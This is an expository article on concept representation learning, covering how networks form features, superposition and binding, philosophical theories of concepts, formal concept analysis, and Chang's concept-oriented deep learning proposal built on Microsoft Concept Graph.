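# Concept representation learning: organising a network's features by concept, instance and attribute

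## What a learned representation is, and what it means to call it ungrouped

Concept representation learning is a way of training neural networks that ties each feature to a concept (bird), an instance (this particular bird) or an attribute (its colour), and links the three in a graph. Chang proposed it in *Concept-Oriented Deep Learning* (2018) as a correction to ordinary training, which Chang says produces "a blob of ungrouped features". Judging that criticism requires knowing what a feature is, how training produces it, and what grouping would add.

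### From a photograph to a vector

Take a photograph with a red cardinal on the left and a blue jay on the right, both common North American songbirds. To a computer the photograph is a grid of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, there are 150,528 of them. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds adjustable offsets called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of the structure of such internal states, describes the rule that takes one layer to the next, which in symbols is

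aₗ = σ(Wₗ aₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

W stands for the weights, b for the biases and σ for the nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in aₗ are activations, and each comes from a unit called a neuron. The whole vector aₗ is the network's representation of the photograph at layer l. Transformers, the design behind most current models, add steps that pass information between parts of the input, but their layers still output vectors.

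Vector sizes vary within DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), which uses three of these models to find doctored images, lists sizes of 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers, with one vector for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The photograph of the two birds therefore becomes a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, plus one vector for the whole picture.

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and uses later in the computation. The simplest case is the activation of a single neuron. A feature can also be a direction in activation space, where each neuron is an axis and each representation is a point. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If v is the furriness direction and a is the activation vector, the dot product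 v·a measures how strongly the network represents the input as furry. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (3, 1), the result is 2.6. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### How training produces features

The network learns these features through training, without anyone writing them by hand. The weights start random. A training program feeds the network examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the output is wrong by some chosen standard), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

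In supervised training, the standard comes from labels that people attach to the examples. Suppose a picture is labelled "cardinal" and the network gives that answer a probability of 0.2. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 1.61, and a change of weights that raises the probability to 0.25 lowers the loss to 1.39. This calculation doesn't include colour. A neuron sensitive to red will form if redness helps raise the probability of the right answer, and probably not otherwise. So only the network's outputs are named by the labels, and the features it forms in between have no names. A weaker form of supervision uses text that already accompanies pictures. OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for captions, and its loss falls when the vectors for an image and its own caption are close together.

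Self-supervised training uses no labels and derives its target from the data. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training collection that includes 1,689 million images, selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. One part of the loss falls when different crops of the same picture get similar vectors. Another part falls when the network correctly predicts the representation of patches hidden from it. In the picture of the two birds, one crop may show mostly the cardinal and another mostly the jay, but the first part of the loss still pulls their vectors together.

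The resulting features often have a recognisable order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. Other researchers inspected text networks one neuron at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although no one had specified that the networks should have such neurons.

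### Probes and transfer

A vector of 384 numbers is hard to interpret by looking at it, so researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the representations of a finished network whose weights stay fixed. To find out whether a layer contains information about redness, they collect its vectors for pictures with and without red objects, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is there in a form a simple classifier can extract. It does not show that the network uses the information, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Since a feature is by definition something the network uses, a successful probe is not enough to establish one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent.

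Transfer means using what a network learned on one task or dataset for another. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), researchers froze the largest DINOv3 model, which has 6.7 billion weights, and trained only a small classifier of about 2.1 million weights to label chest X-rays from the model's 4,096 features. Siméoni's team reports that a single frozen DINOv3 also matches or beats specialised systems at finding objects in photographs and marking out their regions. Features from ordinary training therefore already transfer, and any scheme for grouping them has to improve on that.

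### Two birds in one list

Suppose someone extracts a correct description of the photograph from the network: red, blue, cardinal, jay. The list doesn't show which bird is red. A reader who knows the two species will fill that in from memory, but a cardinal painted blue beside a jay painted red would give the same four entries. The ambiguity grows with the number of birds, because n birds in n different colours allow n! pairings, which is 2 for two birds and 120 for five.

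Here is the same content in grouped form, with the positions added.

| Instance | Concept | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| first bird | cardinal | red | left |
| second bird | jay | blue | right |

Each row is an instance, one individual thing. Cardinal and jay are concepts, general ideas that each cover many things, and an "is a" link connects both to the wider concept bird. Colour and position are attributes, ways in which things can differ, and red is one value of colour. The painted birds would produce a different table.

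### Three complaints under one word

"Ungrouped" can stand for at least three separate complaints about a network's features, and a network may deserve one of them without the others.

The most studied complaint is that a single feature mixes several meanings. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only the first feature is active, reading each feature off with a dot product gives 1 for the first, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so the active feature is easy to identify. If the first and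 third are active together, each gives 0.19, while the second, which is inactive, gives 0.62. The arrangement works only while few features are active at a time, though in hundreds of dimensions there is far more room and the interference is milder. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, applied the idea to the smallest DINOv3 model by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. This produced about 12,000 directions, most of them interpretable, from a space of 384 dimensions.

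Researchers disagree about how much mixing there is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated as inputs, but in both cases it simply adds the name John to the output. A reply by the pseudonymous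 inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged. That is evidence about how many neurons take part in a prediction, and much weaker evidence about whether each has one meaning. Where features do mix, they can be separated with a sparse autoencoder or perhaps with a better architecture. Cammarata retrained Inception with later design improvements and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

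A feature may also have one clean meaning but no label. If DINOv3 has a number for redness, nothing marks it as such. One way to name features is network dissection, which the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains. Researchers take pictures in which people have outlined, say, the heads of birds, and compare the outline with the region where a given unit is strongly active. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 60 pixels, the head covers 50 and they share 40, the score is 40/70, or 0.57. If the score over a whole set of pictures is above a chosen threshold, the unit is labelled "head". A newer alternative is to describe features in writing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote descriptions of a language model's neurons, and a second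 model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the comparison was with random text. The paper also observes that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning depends partly on what one chooses to call a single concept. Labels can also be chosen before training, so that the units in a layer learn to match named concepts from the start.

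Features may be clean and labelled but still not record which of them belong together. The four-word list has this problem, which researchers call the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) traces it to Rosenblatt's 1962 work on early artificial intelligence. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) define binding precisely, requiring a model to recognise both concepts and objects. A model recognises concepts if it scores every value present in a scene above every absent one, so that red scores above green for the photograph of the birds. It recognises objects if it scores every combination present above every absent one, so that "red cardinal" scores above "blue cardinal".

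CLIP is the best-known case of a model that encodes which attribute belongs to which object but often fails to use that information when matching images to captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave it scenes with two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time for coloured geometric shapes and 50% for animals in their own test set, where chance is 50%. They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone to identify the colour of a particular shape, and tested them on combinations that had not occurred in training. Accuracy was 96%. Random guessing among the eight colours would give 12%, but that baseline is too low, because a probe could be right about half the time if the vector recorded both colours but not which object had which.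 A fairer baseline comes from encoders that the researchers deliberately trained to register attributes without linking them to objects, on which the image probe reached 66%. The gap between 66% and 96% is good evidence that CLIP's image vector contains the pairing, and that the comparison between image and caption loses it.

Adding vectors can lose the information about which colour belongs to which bird. If the vector for the photograph were the sum of one vector each for red, cardinal, blue and jay, the painted birds would have the same sum, and no probe could tell the two pictures apart. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately a sum of vectors for the objects, and that each object's vector is approximately a sum of vectors for its properties. The successful probes must therefore rely on the difference between an object's vector and the sum of its property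 vectors.

The remedy for missing links is to tie features to one individual thing, for example by giving each object a separate vector or an index that its features share. Networks sometimes develop a partial version of this on their own. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models which take both images and text use an index based on position to keep objects apart, and traced binding errors to failures of that index. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can tell from the patch vectors of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, whether two patches belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reports that this signal fades with the distance between the patches, and that it separates two things of the same class, such as two birds,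 less reliably than things of different classes.

None of these remedies can replace another. A sparse autoencoder may find a clean direction for red and another for cardinal without linking the two. A layer of named units is still a flat list. An index can group all the features of the bird on the left even if nobody knows what each feature means.

### Two places to start

Data-driven, or bottom-up, learning begins with examples and a loss. Training produces whatever features lower the loss, and people look for concepts among them afterwards. DINOv3 is a nearly pure example. Concept-driven, or top-down, learning begins with specified concepts, such as bird, cardinal, jay and colour, and the training is designed so that particular features correspond to them. Chang uses "bottom-up" and "top-down" slightly differently, to describe reading one grouped structure upwards from the features or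 downwards from the concepts. Chang's proposal is top-down in both senses, and Chang says its main benefits should be that people find the network easier to understand and that what it has learned transfers better to new tasks.

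## Concepts, instances and attributes defined

Top-down training starts from concepts that someone has specified, so its designer needs to distinguish concepts from instances and attributes.

### The three notions

A concept has an extension, the set of things that fall under it, and an intension, the properties those things share. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives the example of the concept human, whose extension includes Socrates and Caesar and whose intension includes walking on two legs and being rational. Two concepts can have the same extension but different intensions. Among living animals, "bird" and "feathered animal" cover the same creatures, but some extinct dinosaurs had feathers without being birds. A network trained on labelled photographs gets only a sample of the extension, and many intensions fit that sample,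 including wrong ones such as "small thing against the sky".

An instance is an individual, so two photographs of the same cardinal are two inputs showing one instance, and a photograph of that cardinal beside a jay is one input showing two instances. The cardinal is the same instance in both of its photographs even though the light, its pose and even its plumage may differ. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, points out that people also have concepts of individuals, such as the politician Ursula von der Leyen. The idea of von der Leyen is a concept in Shea's sense, but the politician herself is still an instance.

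An attribute is a respect in which instances can differ. It works like a function that takes an instance and returns a value, as in colour(this bird) = red. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, treats attributes as "quality dimensions" with a geometry of their own. Weight, for example, is a line that starts at zero and runs in one direction, and the weight of a bird is a point on it. Some attributes need several numbers. Human colour perception has three dimensions, and nobody can give a surface a hue without also giving it a brightness. Gärdenfors calls dimensions tied together in this way "integral", and a group of them forms a domain. A colour is a point in a three-dimensional domain. People have to learn some dimensions. Gärdenfors cites experiments by the psychologist Jean Piaget and others indicating that children under about five confuse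 the volume of a liquid with its height in the container.

Parts differ from narrower kinds, though the two are easy to confuse because "wing" and "cardinal" both seem to sit below "bird". The extension of "bird" includes every cardinal but no wings. A cardinal also has whatever all birds have, whereas a wing doesn't have the bird's weight, beak or age. A concept graph therefore needs an "is a" link from cardinal to bird and a separate "has part" link from bird to wing.

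### What holds a concept together

The classical theory, the oldest account of concepts, treats a concept as a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, a complex concept has conditions that every member must meet and that together are enough for membership, in every possible world. The stock example is bachelor, defined as an unmarried man. Applied to a feature vector, the definition is a checklist in which each condition tests a feature. Anything that passes every test is a member, and all members are equally good examples of the concept.

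Definitions have proved hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) mentions the example of knowledge, which philosophers used to define as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. Psychologists have a different objection. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. A checklist of conditions for being a fruit is compatible with this finding but doesn't explain it.

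On the prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, a thing belongs to a concept if it has enough of the properties that members typically have. A penguin doesn't fly, but it has enough of the others to be a bird. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. In vector terms, the concept is one central vector, and membership depends on the distance from it. A simple distance, which Otsuka gives, adds up the differences on each dimension i after multiplying each by a weight for its importance:

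d(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

According to the exemplar theory, people store several actual members of a concept and compare new things with those. Shea's example is a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, both kept as examples of a spoon. Suppose each spoon is described by its size and by how much of it is wood, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with equal weights of 1. A metal teaspoon is (0.2, 0), a wooden cooking spoon is (0.8, 1), and their average, the prototype, is (0.5, 0.5). A slightly larger wooden spoon at (0.9, 1) is 0.9 from the prototype but only 0.1 from the nearest exemplar. A medium spoon that is half metal and half wood matches the prototype exactly but is 0.8 from either exemplar, so this odd spoon is a perfect example of a spoon under the prototype theory and a poor one under the exemplar theory. Storing exemplars requires several vectors per concept, which takes more memory.

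Similarity of either sort doesn't easily explain deeper judgements about what a thing is. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Some psychologists conclude that people rely on small theories about what causes a thing's appearance. A vector of visible features can't represent such a theory unless something also records which features cause which.

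Shea reports that most researchers now accept a role for prototypes, exemplars and theories, and recommends reserving "concept" for the mental symbol and "conception" for the information attached to it. Rosch had already warned in *Principles of Categorization* against treating the prototype as an object in the head, calling it "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgements about how typical things are. The experiments therefore don't establish that a mind or a network must store a central vector.

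### Concepts as regions of a space

Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces represents these ideas geometrically. Hernández Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* describes the general framework, in which dimensions are ways objects can differ, points are objects and regions are concepts. Gärdenfors adds the condition that a natural concept is a convex region, which is one that contains everything between any two of its points. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them.

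The convexity condition excludes some artificial concepts. One is "grue", invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In a space of colour and time, grue occupies two separate blocks, and the points between them belong to neither. As evidence for the condition, Gärdenfors cites research on colour words in many languages and a 1961 study of American vowels, which formed convex regions when plotted by two of their component frequencies.

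Convex regions also follow from prototypes. Suppose every point belongs to the nearest of several prototypes, by ordinary straight-line distance. A point x is at least as near to p₁ as to p₂ if |x − p₁|² ≤ |x − p₂|². Multiplying out and cancelling |x|² from both sides leaves

2x · (p₂ − p₁) ≤ |p₂|² − |p₁|²

This condition is linear, so it selects every point on one side of a flat boundary. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the boundary is the vertical line x = 2. The region for p₁ contains the points that lie on its side of the boundary with every rival prototype, so it is always convex. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) notes that conceptual spaces can also accommodate exemplars, since a convex region can be built from stored examples. But any convex region containing the two spoons would also contain the half-and-half spoon between them.

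Gärdenfors calls "red" a property because it needs only a single domain. "Apple" combines regions from several domains, such as colour, shape and taste, each weighted by importance. Correlations between domains make it hard to represent such concepts as convex regions. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) points out that if distance is the sum of differences along each dimension, as in the formula above, the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. For example, in a space of age and height, a box for "child" that holds a two-year-old of 85 centimetres and a twelve-year-old of 150 centimetres must also hold a two-year-old of 150 centimetres. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) uses "child" and "adult" to motivate a weaker condition, which requires only the points between each member and some central point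 to belong to the region, so that the region can follow the correlation between age and height more closely.

The evidence for convexity is strongest for colours and sounds, whose dimensions psychologists have measured. The dimensions for birds are mostly unknown. Gärdenfors suggests describing animal shapes by the lengths and angles of connected cylinders, but concedes that researchers have only a rough understanding of how people perceive shape. He also presents convexity as necessary for a natural concept, but perhaps not sufficient.

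### Concepts from a table

Formal concept analysis, which the mathematician Rudolf Wille founded in the early 1980s, starts from a table of objects and yes-or-no attributes and needs no distances. Here "flies" is itself an attribute, whereas in the vocabulary used so far it is one value of the attribute flight. For a set of objects A, A′ is the set of all attributes they share. For a set of attributes B, B′ is the set of all objects that have every one of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so the extension A and the intension B determine each other.

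Suppose a zoo keeps one cardinal, one penguin and one bat, all adult females.

| | Has feathers | Lays eggs | Flies | Gives milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | × | × | × | |
| Penguin | × | × | | |
| Bat | | | × | × |

A set of animals is the extension of a concept if it contains every animal that has all the attributes its members share. Six of the eight possible sets pass this test. The cardinal and the penguin form one of them, because they share feathers and eggs and no other animal has both. The penguin alone fails, because the cardinal also has every attribute the table records for the penguin. The penguin and the bat fail because they share no attributes, so the list of shared attributes is empty and all three animals fit it.

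| Objects (A) | Attributes (B) |
|---|---|
| cardinal, penguin, bat | none |
| cardinal, penguin | has feathers, lays eggs |
| cardinal, bat | flies |
| cardinal | has feathers, lays eggs, flies |
| bat | flies, gives milk |
| none | all four |

These six concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common concept above them and another below. The concept with all three animals is at the top, and the concepts for feathered egg-layers and for fliers are directly below it. The cardinal's concept is below both of those, the bat's is below only fliers, and the empty concept is at the bottom. The closest common concept above the cardinal's and the bat's is fliers, and the closest below feathered egg-layers and fliers is the cardinal's. Larger extensions always go with smaller intensions, so each step down in this table removes animals and adds attributes.

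Formal concept analysis blocks some arbitrary concepts. Otsuka recounts an old objection that defining concepts by abstraction would produce useless ones, such as "red juicy food" from a cherry and a piece of raw meat. In formal concept analysis, two objects form a concept of their own only if no other object has all the attributes they share. But the result depends entirely on the table. If the table had a column for "swims", the penguin would have its own concept. If it included a platypus, which lays eggs and gives milk but has no feathers, "lays eggs" and "has feathers" would no longer apply to the same animals. Someone has to choose the rows and columns, and Otsuka notes that getting such knowledge from human experts was a main obstacle for early AI.

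### Is an instance a very specific concept?

Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021), in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, define a concept as a partial map from features to values, which gives values for some dimensions and leaves the others open. Their concept of a cannonball is {colour: black, shape: circle, weight: heavy}, which leaves position open. Filling in more dimensions or narrowing a range of values makes a concept more specific. An instance is the limit of this process, with one exact value on every dimension.

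This approach is attractive because a single operation can lead from instances to concepts. Suppose one cardinal has hue 3.15, length 22 centimetres and position 5, and another has hue 3.16, length 21 centimetres and position 90. The two birds share no exact values, so Clark and colleagues use intervals, and drop a dimension when its interval would be too long. With suitable limits, this drops position and gives {hue: 3.15 to 3.16, length: 21 to 22}, a rough concept of a red bird of a certain size. The concept also covers birds that nobody has seen, because its extension consists of possible points in the learner's space. On this account "pink elephant" has many instances, whereas in formal concept analysis it has none unless a pink elephant appears in the table.

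The opposing view is that an individual is a different kind of thing from any description, however complete. The best-known argument for it comes from Saul Kripke's work on proper names, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. The name "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel even if it turned out that he had stolen his discovery from someone else, so it can't mean "whoever discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke concluded that a name works like a tag attached to a person, with no descriptive content.

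When a cardinal flies from one branch to another, its position changes, so it becomes a different point in the space but remains the same bird. Two cardinals could also match on every dimension a network measures and still be two birds. A defender of the limiting case could add place and time as dimensions, since two birds can't occupy the same place at once. That would separate the two cardinals, but it wouldn't connect a cardinal's point today with its point yesterday. An instance, as Clark and colleagues use the term, is one situation, closer to a single photograph of a bird than to the bird itself. Their account works well for deciding which concepts apply to a photograph, but recording that two photographs show the same bird takes something more, such as an index that stays the same while the values change.

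The "is a" link also has two meanings. "A cardinal is a bird" means that the extension of "cardinal" is inside the extension of "bird", while "this is a cardinal" means that an individual belongs to the extension of "cardinal". Links of the first kind can be chained, so if a cardinal is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a cardinal is an animal. Chaining links of the second kind can lead to a false conclusion. This bird is a cardinal, and the cardinal is a species, but this bird isn't a species.

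### Cases that strain the definitions

"Red" can be both a value and a concept. An exact shade is a point in the domain of colour, but red covers many shades, so strictly it is a region, and dark red is a smaller region inside it. In a coarse description with only a handful of colour words, red is one of the values. The same region is also a concept, since red things fall under it. The two uses are consistent as long as a designer decides each time whether "red" describes the colour of something, such as a bird, or groups all red things.

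Inheritance is the rule that whatever holds of a concept also holds of everything under it. It avoids repetition, because a graph can record feathers once at "bird" instead of at each of ten thousand species. But if the graph also records "flies" at "bird", it wrongly implies that penguins fly. One strict solution is to remove "flies" from the concept, as in the table above, where feathered egg-layers share only feathers and eggs. Another is to let flight take either value, as Clark and colleagues do for the colour of swans, which can be black or white. Both lose the useful fact that most birds fly. The alternative is to treat "flies" as a default, which holds until something more specific overrides it. Conclusions then become provisional. Someone who hears that Pingu is a bird may infer that it flies, and must take this back on learning that it is a penguin.

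The extension of "pet fish" is easy to work out from "pet" and "fish", since it consists of the things that are both, but the prototype is harder to derive. Shea observes that a typical pet is something like a dog or a cat and a typical fish something like a salmon or a trout, but a typical pet fish is more like a goldfish. Averaging a dog's vector with a trout's won't produce bright orange. Taking the middle of the overlap between two ranges won't either, because that point always lies between the midpoints of the ranges. If goldfish are more brightly coloured than both typical pets and typical fish, the information must come from elsewhere, probably from experience with actual goldfish.

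Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a concept whose instances share no essence. Otsuka asks what football, Go and Tetris have in common with all other games. Each game resembles some others, but football and Tetris need not resemble each other, even if a series of similar games connects them. A checklist of shared features therefore can't define the concept. Exemplars work well, because a new game only has to be close to one that is already known. A single convex region is doubtful as a representation, since some activities that lie between two games may not be games. Clark and colleagues allow for this by forming a concept from several separate regions, and they require convexity only of basic perceptual concepts.

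Justice is harder still, because it isn't clear what the dimensions would be. The classical theory implies that justice has a definition, but philosophers have not agreed on one. Clark and colleagues leave both democracy and tiger to future work, even though tigers have a visible shape. Gärdenfors thinks that concepts based on social roles have some geometric structure, but says that little is known about it. People can still label acts as just or unjust and train a network on the labels. The network then learns the labellers' conception of justice, which other people may dispute in a way that nobody disputes what counts as a cardinal.

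### The basic level

A bulldog is also a dog and an animal, and most people who see one will say "dog". Psychologists call this middle level of generality the basic level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, looked for it by asking 200 students to list the attributes of things such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Furniture had 3 such attributes, chair, table and lamp averaged 9.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair averaged 10.3, so most of the gain came between furniture and chair. Descriptions of body movements showed a similar jump, from 1 shared movement for furniture to 11.7 at the level of chair and 12.3 below it, because people sit on all chairs in much the same way but make hardly any movements that are common to all furniture.

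Rosch proposed that people want the most information for the least effort. Narrow categories allow more predictions but require finer distinctions, many of which don't matter for the purpose at hand. Rosch and colleagues expressed this balance through cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of the attributes its members share.

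For example, a house has two kitchen chairs, two living-room chairs, two kitchen tables and two living-room tables. All eight have legs, but only the chairs have a seat and a back. Furniture scores 1, because legs are the only common attribute and everything with legs is furniture. Chair scores 0.5 for legs, because half the things with legs are chairs, and 1 each for the seat and the back, for a total of 2.5. Kitchen chair scores 0.25 for legs, 0.5 each for the seat and the back, and 0.5 for being in the kitchen, for a total of 1.75. Chair scores highest because chairs have three attributes in common and share only one of them, legs, with tables.

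The researchers were surprised to find that bird was a basic category for the students, like chair. They had expected cardinal, eagle and sparrow to be basic, with bird above them. But the students listed 11 attributes for bird, an average of 14.7 for the three birds and 15.3 for still narrower kinds, so bird already had about three quarters of the attributes they could list for a bird such as a cardinal. Rosch attributed this to the students' limited knowledge of nature. Later work on experts supports her explanation. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that people sorted things in their own field of expertise into narrower categories as fast as into basic ones, and used the narrower names just as often.

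Some attributes presuppose the categories they are supposed to explain. Rosch later noticed that the students had called a piano "large", which is true for furniture but false next to a building, and that "seat" hardly makes sense to someone who doesn't yet know what a chair is. Anyone who specifies concepts and attributes before training therefore has to choose them together, and with a particular user in mind, since a birdwatcher would want "cardinal" where most people would be content with "bird".

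## Concept-oriented deep learning: the proposal in full

A designer who specifies concepts before training needs a source for them and a way to attach features to them. Chang's 2018 proposal for concept-oriented deep learning (CODL) addresses both needs. It takes its concepts from a graph that Microsoft built from web pages, and much of its training method from a 2016 system for learning new classes of images over time. Its reasons for using concepts come from writing about education.

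### The argument from the classroom

Educators use "deep learning" to mean connecting new facts to concepts one already has, and "surface learning" to mean memorising facts in isolation. Chang applies this distinction to machines, taking it from sources that include a guide for engineering lecturers, a handbook for secondary-school teachers and an article in *School Library Monthly*.

Chang argues that understanding and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems come from knowing concepts, which hold across situations, rather than facts, which belong to a particular time, place or situation. On this view, neural networks memorise facts as features, and training leaves these as "a blob of ungrouped features". This makes networks hard for people to understand and prevents what they have learned from carrying over to new tasks. Chang therefore proposes that training tie features to concepts from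 the start, which would fix both problems. Chang also expects such a network to need fewer labelled examples and adapt better to a new context.

The step from features to facts is doubtful. "This cardinal sat on this branch on Tuesday" is a fact about one occasion, but a feature for redness is active for cardinals, tomatoes and fire engines, so it already has some of the generality that Chang reserves for concepts. The claim that features don't transfer was also too strong, as DINOv3's results on chest X-rays show. *Concept Representation Learning with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Chang, 2021) still lists limited transferability among the limitations of deep learning, but it also describes ordinary self-supervised training as a way to learn general, transferable features.

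The argument also uses "understanding" in two senses. The teaching literature is about whether a pupil understands the subject, but the complaint about networks is that people don't understand the network. A pupil can master chemistry without the teacher knowing how the pupil thinks about it, so evidence that concepts help pupils doesn't show that concepts make a network easier to interpret.

The 2018 paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how ungrouped a trained network's features are or test the promised gains. A direct test would be to train two networks of the same size on the same pictures, tie the features of only one to concepts, and compare how well people understand each network and how well each does on a new task. Support for the proposal has to come from other work that resembles some part of it.

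### From labelled pixels to labelled features

Chang groups features by analogy with image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture. In a photograph of two cardinals, class segmentation labels the pixels of both birds "cardinal", instance segmentation gives each bird its own label, and part segmentation divides each bird into wings, beak and so on. CODL would label features in the same way and add a level for attributes.

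| Level | Label on a pixel | Label on a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | cardinal | belongs to "cardinal" |
| Instance | first cardinal | belongs to the first cardinal |
| Attribute | (none) | belongs to colour |
| Component | wing | belongs to the wing |

Chang defines a concept representation as a concept with its instances and attributes, all the features tied to any of these, and the representations of the concept's components.

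The analogy is imperfect because a pixel sits at one place in one picture, so it can belong to a single bird, while a network computes the same features for every picture. A unit for redness would belong to a cardinal in one photograph and to a fire engine in the next. One solution is to give each feature a permanent owner, with separate redness units for cardinals and for fire engines. For 1,000 concepts with 10 attributes each, that takes 10,000 groups of features, compared with 1,010 if the concepts share attributes, and nothing the network learns about red cardinals would help it with red fire engines. The alternative is to share the features and reassign them to the things in each picture, which requires a mechanism for binding. Chang's phrase "the concept that owns the feature" suggests permanent owners, but labels for individual birds only make sense if they change from picture to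 picture. The paper doesn't specify which approach to use, and gives no loss function that would make a feature match its label.

### The concept graph

Chang recommends that designers take their names for concepts, instances and attributes from Microsoft Concept Graph where they can, so that the network can draw on what the graph already records. A network that recognises a cardinal could then look up that it is a bird and an animal without having learned either concept. The graph grew out of Probase, a database that Microsoft's researchers extracted automatically from web pages. Its vocabulary is nearly the same as CODL's. Microsoft (2016) gives the example of "emerging markets" as a concept, China as an instance, China's population as an attribute with the value 1.3 billion, and a link from emerging markets to the related concept of newly industrialised countries.

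In *Probase* (2012), Wu, Li and colleagues explain how the extraction works. A program searches 1.68 billion web pages for fixed patterns. When it finds "domestic animals such as cats", it records that a cat is a domestic animal. The phrase "animals other than dogs such as cats" is harder, because grammatically it could also mean that a cat is a dog. The program skips such phrases on its first pass. By the next pass it has counted far more statements that cats are animals than that cats are dogs, so it chooses the reading with the higher count. The 2012 version had 2.65 million concepts, compared with about 25,000 in WordNet, an older database of word meanings, and 92.8% of its "is a" pairs were correct. Chang's figure of 5.4 million concepts fits the public release of 2016. Netzschleuder's *Microsoft Concept Graph* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of network data, lists 5,376,526 concepts,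 12.5 million instances and 33.4 million "is a" relations.

What attracted Chang to this graph, besides its size, was that its links come with probabilities. The most important is typicality, which measures how good an example of a concept something is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *How to Make a Semantic Network Probabilistic*, give the simplest formula:

P(e | c) = n(c, e) / Σᵢ n(c, eᵢ)

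Here n(c, e) is the number of times e appears in the web pages as an example of the concept c, and the sum covers all examples of c. For the concept "bird", the count is 279 for the robin and 130 for the chicken, so the robin is about 2.1 times as typical a bird. Word counts alone would rank the chicken higher, since "chicken" occurs 7,084 times in the data and "robin" only 537 times. Wu and colleagues also multiply each count by the plausibility of the link, which is the probability that at least one of the sentences supporting it is right. If two independent sentences each have a 50% chance of being right, the plausibility is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

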